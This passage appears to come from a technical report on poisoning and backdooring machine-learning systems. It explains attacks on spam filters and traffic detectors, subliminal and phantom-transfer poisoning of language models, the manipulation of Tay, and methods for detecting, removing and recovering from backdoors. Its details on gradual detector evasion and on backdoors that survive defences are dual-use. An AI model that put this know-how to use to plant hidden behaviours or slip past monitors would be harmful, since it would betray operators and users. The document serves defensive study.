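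An attacker can send spam filled with ordinary words, so that a filter retrained on it learns to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. If users lose enough mail, they may switch the filter off and see the attacker's advertisements. A company could also use the attack to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid.

SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). Without a smoothing step that matters mainly for very rare words, the score is

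N_H·n_S / (N_H·n_S + N_S·n_H)

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and n_S and n_H are the numbers of each that contain the word. To classify a message, the filter ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6 and combines the most extreme of the remaining scores, up to 150.

Suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word appears in 50 of the spam messages and 500 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 50/550, or about 0.09, which is good evidence that a message is legitimate. The filter then trains on 500 attack messages that contain the word and are labeled as spam. The word now appears in 550 of 5,500 spam messages, the same 10% rate as in legitimate ones, so its score rises to 0.50 and it no longer counts as evidence either way.

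An attacker needs far fewer messages to raise the score of a rarer word. A word found in one spam message and ten legitimate ones also starts at 0.09, but 100 attack messages raise it to 0.91. The same 100 messages would raise the more common word only to 0.23. However, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that a rare word seldom appears in the mail the attacker wants to block. He can compensate by including many rare words.

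Nelson and colleagues put a whole word list into each attack message. One list was an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words, and another contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They started with 10,000 emails, half of them spam. When attack messages with the Usenet list made up 1 percent of the training data, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

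The figure of 1 percent understates the size of the attack. At 204 messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original collection, so each attack message was over 300 times as long as an average email. A length limit would have caught them. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adapt to such a check but did not test this.

Users would also notice the loss of a third of their mail, and the attacker wants them to. A more selective version, the focused attack, is easier to miss. The attacker guesses words from one expected message, such as the product names in a competitor's bid, and sends spam containing them. A recipient who doesn't know that the bid was sent has little reason to look for it in the spam folder. In tests with 20 target messages and 300 attack messages, guessing 30 percent of a target's words changed its classification 60 percent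 of the time. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16 percent of the original training mail, although they are 6 percent of the 5,000 messages it reports.

### When a filter labels its own training data

Every attack message in these experiments really was spam. A flaw can reinforce itself only through self-labelled feedback, in which a model labels new examples and the next version learns from those labels.

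Suppose that, after the 500 attack messages, the filter mislabels as spam 200 new legitimate messages containing the common word, then learns from them. N_S rises to 5,700 and n_S to 750, so the word's score rises from 0.50 to 0.57. If a person had corrected the labels before the filter learned from them, the same 200 messages would have lowered the score to 0.43.

Nelson and colleagues did not test this loop. In SpamBayes, the rise to 0.57 would have no immediate effect because the filter ignores scores up to 0.6. The word would count against a message only after about 324 such mistakes.

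The outcome also depends on how long old mail stays in the training data. Suppose the organisation discards all the old mail and trains on a new batch with the original numbers of messages and no attack mail. If the old filter mislabelled 200 of the 500 legitimate messages containing the word, the new score is 0.43. If it mislabelled 400, the new score is 0.79, and the new filter treats the word as evidence of spam even though the attacker has stopped.

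A simple model shows when a flaw can sustain itself. Let e_t be the number of bad examples in training round t, a the number the attacker adds in each round, and g the average number of new bad examples that each old one causes in the next round:

e_(t+1) = a + g·e_t

If a is 100 and g is 0.5, the number settles at 200. Once the attacker stops, it falls to 100, then 50, then 25. If g is greater than 1, the number grows without the attacker's help until the system runs out of examples to mislabel. Users who rescue messages from the spam folder lower g, but Nelson and colleagues note that the typical user rarely looks there.

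### Changing what counts as normal traffic

Feedback can also work through the choice of training data. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that looks for unusual traffic volumes between the hubs of a large network. It is meant to catch events such as denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a target with traffic.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. On Abilene, an American research network, four directions captured most of the variation in traffic. The detector splits each new measurement into a part that lies along those directions and a remainder r. It raises an alarm if

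‖r‖² > Q

where ‖r‖² is the squared size of the remainder and Q is a threshold calculated from the training data.

The attacker sends extra traffic, or chaff, along the route he plans to flood later. In the most practical version, he adds more chaff when the route is already busy, which increases the variation in its traffic. PCA then shifts its directions towards that route, so a later flood leaves a smaller remainder outside those directions and may not set off the alarm.

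An earlier paper by the same team, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), reports that the unpoisoned detector missed 4 percent of simulated attacks. A week of chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4 percent doubled the miss rate, and an increase of 10 percent raised it to 24 percent.

Spreading the poisoning over several weeks makes it harder to notice. The operator retrains the detector each week on the previous week's traffic, after removing anything the current detector flagged. A small amount of chaff escapes the detector and stays in the training data, so the next detector lets a little more through.

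For example, suppose a simpler detector raises an alarm when volume is more than 20 percent above the previous week's average. Doubling the volume at once would set off the alarm, but raising it by 10 percent a week would more than double it in eight weeks (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14) without triggering it. Herpig's hypothetical attacker, who switches on a few more computers each Saturday, uses the same method.

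In the 2008 experiments, increasing the volume by 5 percent a week gave the attacker a 50 percent chance of evading the PCA detector after three weeks. Huang and colleagues compare weekly growth of 1, 2, 5 and 15 percent. The two faster schedules substantially increased the miss rate within a few weeks, while the slower ones took much longer.

The 2009 paper tested gradual poisoning on simulated traffic because the real traffic in Rubinstein and colleagues' six months of Abilene data changed too much for PCA to work consistently from one week to the next. Their results show that the attack can defeat the detector under stable conditions, but not how quickly it would work on a real network.

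The poisoned detector also can't sustain the flaw by itself, because it lets chaff into the training data but doesn't produce any. If the attacker stops and the operator trains only on the following week's traffic, the new training data contains no chaff. This case supports step 4 while the attacker remains active, but gives little reason to expect the flaw to last afterwards.

### Keeping harmful examples out of the next round

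Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. It tests each candidate message by training a filter with and without that message, then comparing how the two versions perform on other mail. To make the effect of a single message visible, they used training sets of only 20 messages and test sets of 50, and repeated the comparison five times.

Each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every attack message with no false positives, but 120 ordinary messages are too few to rule out a false positive rate of one or two percent.

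RONI failed against focused attacks. These attacks target a future email, so the damage may not appear in any message available for testing. A backdoor is similarly hard to detect because an ordinary test set doesn't contain its trigger. Testing each of a large language model's training documents separately would also take far too much computation, though a developer could test them in batches.

The team's other defence was to recalculate the filter's thresholds after each attack, assuming that poisoning raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as "unsure" even when the attacker controlled only 1 percent of the training data, so users would have lost most of the filter's benefit.

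For the traffic detector, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced ordinary variance with a measure based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), which Neural Cleanse also uses. The readings 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of about 1.2 and a MAD of 1. Changing the 12 to 40 raises the standard deviation to about 10.1 but leaves the MAD at 1, so a few extreme readings have much less influence on what the detector treats as normal. The team also chose an alarm threshold better suited to data with occasional large values.

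With moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector performed little better than chance, while the new one kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Without poisoning, the two performed about equally well. The protection has a limit, because a median moves once enough readings have changed. Giving PCA more directions did not help, according to the 2008 paper.

### Tay, a corruption that everyone could see

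An operator can respond quickly when the harm is obvious. Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, promising on Tay's website that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Users soon had it posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, as International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports.

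Tay is weaker evidence about retraining than its reputation suggests. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016), Microsoft found that users could make the bot repeat a message by writing "repeat after me". Repeating a message doesn't require changing a model's weights, so at least some of the offensive posts may have involved no learning.

Tay's posts were public, and anyone could recognise them as offensive without understanding the software. A missing business email or a slightly more tolerant traffic detector produces no such obvious sign. Taking Tay offline stopped the harm but did not repair the bot. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally released it again during testing on 30 March. It posted about drugs, and Microsoft took it offline again.

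### Traits hidden in another model's outputs

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. If the teacher is poisoned, the student may learn the flaw from examples that display it. Removing those examples may not be enough to prevent this, because a student can also pick up a trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

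In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) investigate when the procedure works. They instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer containing anything other than numbers and separators. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction about cats. The student may then name cats much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

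A person searching the training data could miss this, since the numbers would contain no mention of cats. If a developer trains a new model on the old one's outputs, a flaw could also pass to the new model, as it did in Thompson's compiler.

The effect is less dependable than this suggests. Nief and colleagues mostly trained their students with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper alternative to changing all the weights. For a matrix of original weights W₀, LoRA computes

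W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

Training leaves W₀ fixed and adjusts only B and A, two narrow matrices whose shared dimension is the rank r. The number α controls the size of the change. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. Nief and colleagues suggest that at some ranks the student imitates the teacher's numbers through a change that also affects which animal it chooses.

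The results also depended on the system prompt, the instructions that accompany a conversation. The table shows how often students of a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves. Before training, the rate was 8.9 percent. "Qwen" and "ChatGPT" refer to prompts that identify the student as that model, although the student was always a Qwen model.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
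|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The training prompt therefore works much like an accidental trigger. Switching off the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. An auditor who tests a student with a different prompt could miss a trait that customers using the training prompt would encounter regularly.

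Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and results from LoRA settings and context. Their evidence comes mainly from two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3-4B, and they found no transfer in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service changes the weights, so the LoRA explanation remains untested for those models.

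### Poisoning a student through its teacher

An attacker does not have to rely on the number lists. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into a poisoning attack that they report works across different teachers, students and targets. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example, and it could plant behaviour that appeared only after the model was given a password. They recommend examining the trained model as well as the data.

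These results and Nief's are about different procedures, so the fragility of the number experiment doesn't guarantee that the modified attack will fail. *Beyond Owls* (2026) also claims that subliminal learning can transfer backdoors and learned capabilities as well as preferences.

Nief and colleagues cite one defence that worked against the original effect. Other researchers found the points in the training text where the teacher and student would have chosen different tokens, and excluded those tokens from training. The trait then no longer transferred. A developer who has the teacher's text but can't run the teacher would find that comparison difficult.

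*Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes using several teachers instead of one. A quirk that only one teacher has should then influence the student less. The developer would still need teachers with separate training histories, because models trained on the same poisoned web pages could all pass on the same flaw.

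## Replacing a poisoned model that is already in use

*Plato's Form* (2026) points out that discovering that a model is poisoned doesn't make it safe to use again. The operator still has to confirm the flaw, find the bad data, retrain from a clean starting point, check the new model and get it to every user.

In 2020 few organisations were ready to replace a poisoned model. *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with 28 organisations, mostly in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. Ten said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, more than named any other, and another four named backdoors. But 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The sample included no startups, which were probably no better prepared.

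### Confirming the flaw

A security team usually limits the damage from an attack before it looks for the cause, for example by disconnecting a computer infected with ransomware. Kumar and colleagues expect a poisoned model to be harder to isolate, because other systems depend on its outputs and may fail when it stops. Microsoft could suspend its chatbot Tay, but a company may not be able to suspend a model that runs on its customers' own devices.

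Filtering a poisoned model's inputs can limit the harm until the model is replaced. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) draw on their experience of attacking deployed systems with millions of users. They found it more practical to leave a model unchanged and guard it with separate defences, which engineers can update quickly when a new attack appears. They were writing about adversarial inputs, but a filter can also block a known trigger. It would have to block inexact copies too, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these often work.

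To confirm the flaw, an investigator needs the suspicious input, the settings and an exact copy of the weights that produced the output. The investigator may also have to run the input many times, because language models choose their words partly at random. If a trigger causes the bad output only 2 percent of the time, it takes about 150 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that output again. Ten of the 28 organisations in Kumar's study rented machine learning as a service, so they had no model file to preserve, and the provider could have replaced the model before an investigation began.

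### Finding the bad data

Once investigators know the trigger, they can run experiments to look for the data that caused it. They split the training data in half, train a model on each half, and see which model reacts to the trigger. If all the poison came in one of 1,000 batches, ten rounds of halving would isolate it.

This search doesn't work well when the poison is scattered through the dataset. If 600 poisoned documents are spread evenly, each half contains about 300, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to plant their simple backdoor. Training on either half would produce a backdoored model, so the investigators would have to keep splitting both. Using small models might at least reduce the computation each test needs, since 250 documents were enough at every model size in that experiment.

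Good records can make such experiments unnecessary. For each item, a developer can record where it came from, when it arrived, who labelled it and which versions of the model trained on it. If one poisoned document turns up, the developer can then pull out everything else from the same website or contractor. A web address alone is not enough, because the page may have changed since the crawler copied it. A 32-byte hash of each document would at least show whether a copy found later matches the one used in training. The hashes for a billion documents would take up only 32 gigabytes.

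Help Net Security advises companies to ask their model suppliers how they control their data sources and try to detect poisoning. The answers show whether the supplier could trace a bad document if somebody found one, but they can't prove that the data are clean.

### Going back to an earlier version

The quickest repair is to put an older model back into service. Storage is rarely an obstacle to keeping old versions. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes 14 gigabytes, so a year of weekly versions would fit on a one-terabyte disk.

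If the operator knows the trigger, they can quickly find the last clean version. They test the middle version, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. For 52 weekly versions, this takes about six tests. The search is reliable only if the backdoor persists once it appears. If it faded during some weeks of clean training, the search could stop at a version that only looks clean.

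This works well for a spam filter whose attacker arrived in March, although the operator loses whatever the filter has learned since then. It works badly for poison scattered through a single long training run. If n poisoned documents fall at random positions among T training steps, the first one arrives on average at about step

T / (n + 1)

If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly across 100,000 training steps, the first appears around step 400. Nearly every saved copy of the weights would have been trained on some poison, and going back to the last clean one would preserve almost none of the original training.

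Some developers prepare for deleting training data later by dividing it into, say, 20 parts and training a separate model on each. The system combines the models' answers by vote, and the developer has to retrain only the models whose data turn out to be bad. If all the poison came from one supplier and went into one part, the repair takes a twentieth as much computation as full training. But if 250 poisoned documents were spread across the parts at random, the chance that a given part contained none would be 0.95²⁵⁰, or about three in a million, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models.

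### Choosing a clean starting point

A developer without a usable earlier version may start from someone else's published pretrained model. If that model contains the backdoor, whether further training removes it depends partly on the method. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, by Luong and Chen, finds that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed, is notably bad at removing backdoors from poisoned pretrained models. The changes LoRA makes are far weaker than the original weights. They also align poorly with the directions that matter for the clean task and overlap with those that respond to the trigger.

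Training from scratch on checked data avoids the problem, but few organisations can afford it for a large language model. In *Cut the Deadwood Out*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2025) consider backdoors discovered only after deployment, when computing costs and missing data make retraining unattractive. They replace selected parts of the poisoned model with the corresponding parts of a second model. The second model must be compatible with the first, and if both were derived from the same poisoned model, the replacement parts may carry the same flaw.

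### Unlearning the bad examples

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular examples without repeating the whole training. One simple version reverses the usual training step:

w ← w + η · ∇L(f(x; w), y)

Here x and y are a poisoned example and its label. The plus sign means the update moves the weights in the direction that *raises* the loss, so the model becomes less likely to give the poisoned answer. The developer usually trains on good examples at the same time to limit the damage to the model's other behavior.

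In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models. The types of poisoning included attacks meant to lower general performance and attacks on specific inputs. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large computing budget, and offered little benefit over retraining.

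The result is discouraging because the test gave the defender a list of the bad examples, which unlearning requires and operators find hard to get. The formula also makes the failure plausible. Raising the loss on one poisoned photograph trains the model to answer differently on that photograph, but the model can do this without losing the general association that the photograph helped to create.

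Knowing the trigger can help more than knowing the poisoned examples. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) finds that a backdoor in a language model can correspond to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Simply deleting that direction made the models less safe because it overlapped with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. The paper's NEEDLE method instead edits the weights layer by layer while preserving the part related to refusal. In tests on two model families and six attacks, NEEDLE achieved the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared, and the models lost little ability.

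### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

An operator may be able to remove a backdoor's effects without knowing the trigger, or even whether a backdoor exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for some problems, even for the kind of undetectable backdoor that Goldwasser's earlier team had constructed.

The idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a linear rule f. For any x and r,

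f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Suppose a bank has a suspect model h that usually agrees with f. For each input x, the bank draws a random r and computes h(x + r) − h(r) instead of h(x). Adding r scrambles any trigger an attacker has hidden in x.

In the simplest setting, the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so x + r is completely random. If h is wrong on a share ε of all inputs, each of the two answers is wrong with probability ε, and their difference is wrong with probability at most 2ε, or 2 percent when ε is 1 percent. If the bank repeats the calculation with 15 different values of r and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls below one in a billion, though this requires 30 queries to the model instead of one.

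The guarantee depends on the true rule, not on what the attacker did to the model, and the bank doesn't need to see the weights. The paper extends the approach from linear rules to polynomials and another class of mathematically regular functions. No such rule is known for recognising stop signs or giving medical advice. For example, adding a random picture to a photograph of a stop sign doesn't produce a new photograph whose correct label reveals the original's label.

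### Planting backdoors to remove one

For language models, researchers have to rely on experiments. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), a news report from November 2026 (Antipov 2026), describes three ways to neutralise backdoors. One works only during training, so it can't help an operator whose model is already in use. It steers the malicious behaviour into a separate part of the model, which the developer switches off before release. In most tests on four model families, this reduced the attack success rate from 100 percent to between 0 and 10 percent.

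*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) presents the method most relevant to such an operator. It requires neither knowledge of the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

Li and Kim first looked for where a backdoor is stored. Each layer, or block, of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes the information at each position. In a poisoned Llama 2 model, they undid the changes that the poisoned training had made to one part or the other. Undoing the changes to the MLPs removed the backdoor, but undoing those to attention did not. They had to restore the MLPs in at least 12 consecutive blocks because the model stored the backdoor many times over, so a defender can't remove it by cutting out one small piece.

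An operator has no record of what the poisoned training changed, so Li and Kim plant new backdoors to find out which parts a backdoor tends to use. They train one copy of the suspect model on clean examples plus a backdoor of their own, and another copy on the clean examples alone. Subtracting the second set of weights from the first gives Δ, the change due to the new backdoor. An existing backdoor is present in both copies and largely cancels out. They do this six times with different triggers and behaviours, and score each channel j, a small group of weights, by

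s_j = average of ‖Δ_j‖ + λ · average of max(0, cos(Δ_j, Δ′_j))

The first term is large if planting backdoors changes the channel a lot. The second term compares pairs of planted backdoors, Δ and Δ′, and is large if they change the channel in the same direction. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01. They then reset the highest-scoring channels to random values and train the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

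The table shows attack success rates, averaged over five kinds of attack, when the defender could change all the weights. CROW is a competing repair method. Two averages differ from the paper's printed averages, which do not match its own individual results.

| Llama 2 model and planted behaviour | No repair | 200 clean examples only | CROW | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, slanted sentiment | 28.2% | 29.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
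| 13 billion, slanted sentiment | 52.4% | 52.2% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| 7 billion, needless refusals | 82.0% | 82.7% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
| 13 billion, needless refusals | 87.7% | 87.8% | 68.4% | 26.5% |

Training on 200 clean examples alone did not weaken the backdoors here, while Li and Kim's method weakened them greatly. The sentiment averages make every method look slightly better than it is, because two of the five attacks worked less than 7 percent of the time to begin with. The last row is the most worrying, because at a success rate of 26.5 percent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

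The repaired models kept most of their abilities. After one of the sentiment attacks, the repaired 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.6 percent on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 66.3 percent for a clean model. It scored 5.7 for conversation, while the clean model scored 6.3 and the poisoned one 3.5. On school mathematics problems it scored 17.6 percent, about the same as after simple training on clean examples (17.5 percent) but below the clean model's 23.0 percent.

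The repair takes twelve extra training runs, two for each of six planted backdoors, followed by a final run. Planting fewer backdoors saves money but weakens the repair. In a test where the defender could change only an added adapter, the attack still succeeded 40.9 percent of the time after a repair with one planted backdoor, compared with 10.7 percent after a repair with six. The defender must also decide what percentage of channels to reset. Li and Kim chose 3 percent for the smaller model and 8 percent for the larger, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the choice was right.

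Other researchers plant a single backdoor and then train the model to ignore it, hoping that this will also remove an unknown one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) bases this method on the observation that different backdoors for the same task can change a model's internal activity in very similar ways. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with the procedure. Planting the known backdoor erased about 56 percent of the original ones, and removing it eliminated almost all the rest. When several backdoors had been planted together, removing one that the defender knew about also removed 52 of 60 others. An operator could not tell whether a particular model was among the eight cases where the other backdoor survived.

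### Repairs that five examples can undo

Developers usually test a repair by trying the trigger again and counting how often the attack still succeeds. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) shows why this test can mislead. The paper studies backdoors in LoRA adapters, the small files of added weights that developers share online. An adapter consists of two matrices, A and B. Matrix A transforms the incoming information, and matrix B converts the result into a change in the model's output.

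A quick way to disable the backdoor is to remove from B the direction u along which the trigger acts:

B′ = (I − u·uᵀ)·B

In Fu and Gao's tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 percent to zero in less than five seconds. They also found almost the same direction as u without the trigger, by adding a harmless phrase such as ", thank you" to the model's inputs.

The researchers then trained the repaired adapters on just five poisoned examples. After one pass through the examples, the backdoor's success rate was back to between 91.7 and 100 percent for most of the existing methods they tried. These included NEEDLE, a separate method by Li and Kim for cleaning adapters, and the method in *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which builds a correction for a poisoned adapter within 20 seconds. After the same training, the success rate was still zero in a model that had never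 contained the backdoor.

The loan model used earlier to explain why backdoors survive clean training also explains the rebound. In that model, a hidden unit picks up the trigger t through a weight a and passes it on through a weight u. Setting u to zero disables the backdoor but leaves a intact. When a poisoned example next appears, the slope for u, (p − y)·a·t, is not zero, so training quickly restores the connection. In a clean model, a is close to zero, so training has to build both weights.

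The practical difference is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers, because the attack's success rate on the clean model also reached 100 percent after a second pass. An attacker who can keep adding poisoned examples will succeed either way. The rebound matters most to an operator who edits the weights and then resumes training on data that still contains a few poisoned examples. Fu and Gao propose a more thorough edit that kept the success rate at zero after the first pass. An extended version, which adds directions taken from a harmless adapter, held it to about 43 percent after the second pass in their larger test. Much of this evidence comes from models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights.

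### Checking the replacement

If the trigger is known, the operator can test the model with it and set an upper limit on the remaining risk. If none of n independent tests sets off the backdoor, the operator can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n, which is 1 percent after 300 such tests. Testing cannot give the same assurance about a trigger that nobody has found. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues listed validating a patched model among the field's unsolved problems.

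The new model also has to do the old one's job, and an equal score doesn't guarantee that it can. Two classifiers that are each 95 percent accurate can make their errors on entirely different inputs, and would then disagree on 10 percent of all inputs. Other software may also be tuned to the old model's particular mistakes.

Evtimov and colleagues saw in practice that a model can be slow to replace when other programs depend on its outputs. Some programs expected the outputs to be distributed in a particular way, and others relied on stored results from the old version. Engineers had to keep the old model running beside the new one until the new one had processed enough data, so they couldn't release urgent fixes, and known weaknesses often persisted for long periods. Herpig emphasised infrequent retraining as a reason models are slow to replace, but these dependencies also cause delay. An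 operator can shorten this delay by keeping the original inputs and running them through the new model in advance.

### Medical devices, hosted models and downloaded weights

How quickly a finished replacement reaches its users depends on who controls the copies, and sometimes on a regulator.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before they go on sale. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

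Such a plan could speed up the repair of a poisoned model. If it covers retraining on new scans with the same network design, the manufacturer can retrain without the bad scans and use the tests already agreed. A repair that needs a different design may fall outside the plan. The plan doesn't guarantee that the next version is clean, because a backdoored model can pass tests of ordinary accuracy. If the plan permits regular retraining on data from hospitals, an attacker who can reach those data gets repeated chances to poison the model, as in the case of the spam filter.

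Companies that host language models on their own servers can replace a poisoned model most easily, because they can switch every customer to a new one at once. The large ones now release new models several times a year, so the claim that operators rarely replace their models is out of date for these systems. However, providers often keep older versions available for customers whose software depends on them, so a poisoned version may remain in use after a new one is released.

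A new version may also inherit the flaw if developers build it by further post-training the same pretrained model, reusing the old web text or training on the previous model's answers. Suppose a provider replaces its model every two months and each successor has an 80 percent chance of inheriting a particular backdoor. The backdoor then lasts for 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 versions on average, or ten months. Its lifespan here depends less on the release schedule than on what the versions have in common, although Musser and colleagues expected frequent retraining to make weaknesses short-lived. Outsiders can seldom check what the versions share, because most providers don't publish their training data.

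Nobody controls all the copies of an open-weight model. The publisher can replace the file on its download page and post a warning, but it can't replace the copies people have already downloaded, and it may not know who has them. Some of those people will have retrained the model, merged it with another or republished it under a new name, and people who use those versions may never learn where they came from. Taking down the original page can make matters worse if the warning disappears with it.

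Adapters are an exception if users have kept them separate from the model. Fu and Gao confirm that a backdoor planted through a LoRA adapter lies entirely within the adapter. Deleting that file therefore restores the original model immediately, though the user also loses any useful skill the adapter added. A user who has merged the adapter into the model's weights to make the model run faster needs a saved copy of either the original model or the adapter to undo the merge.
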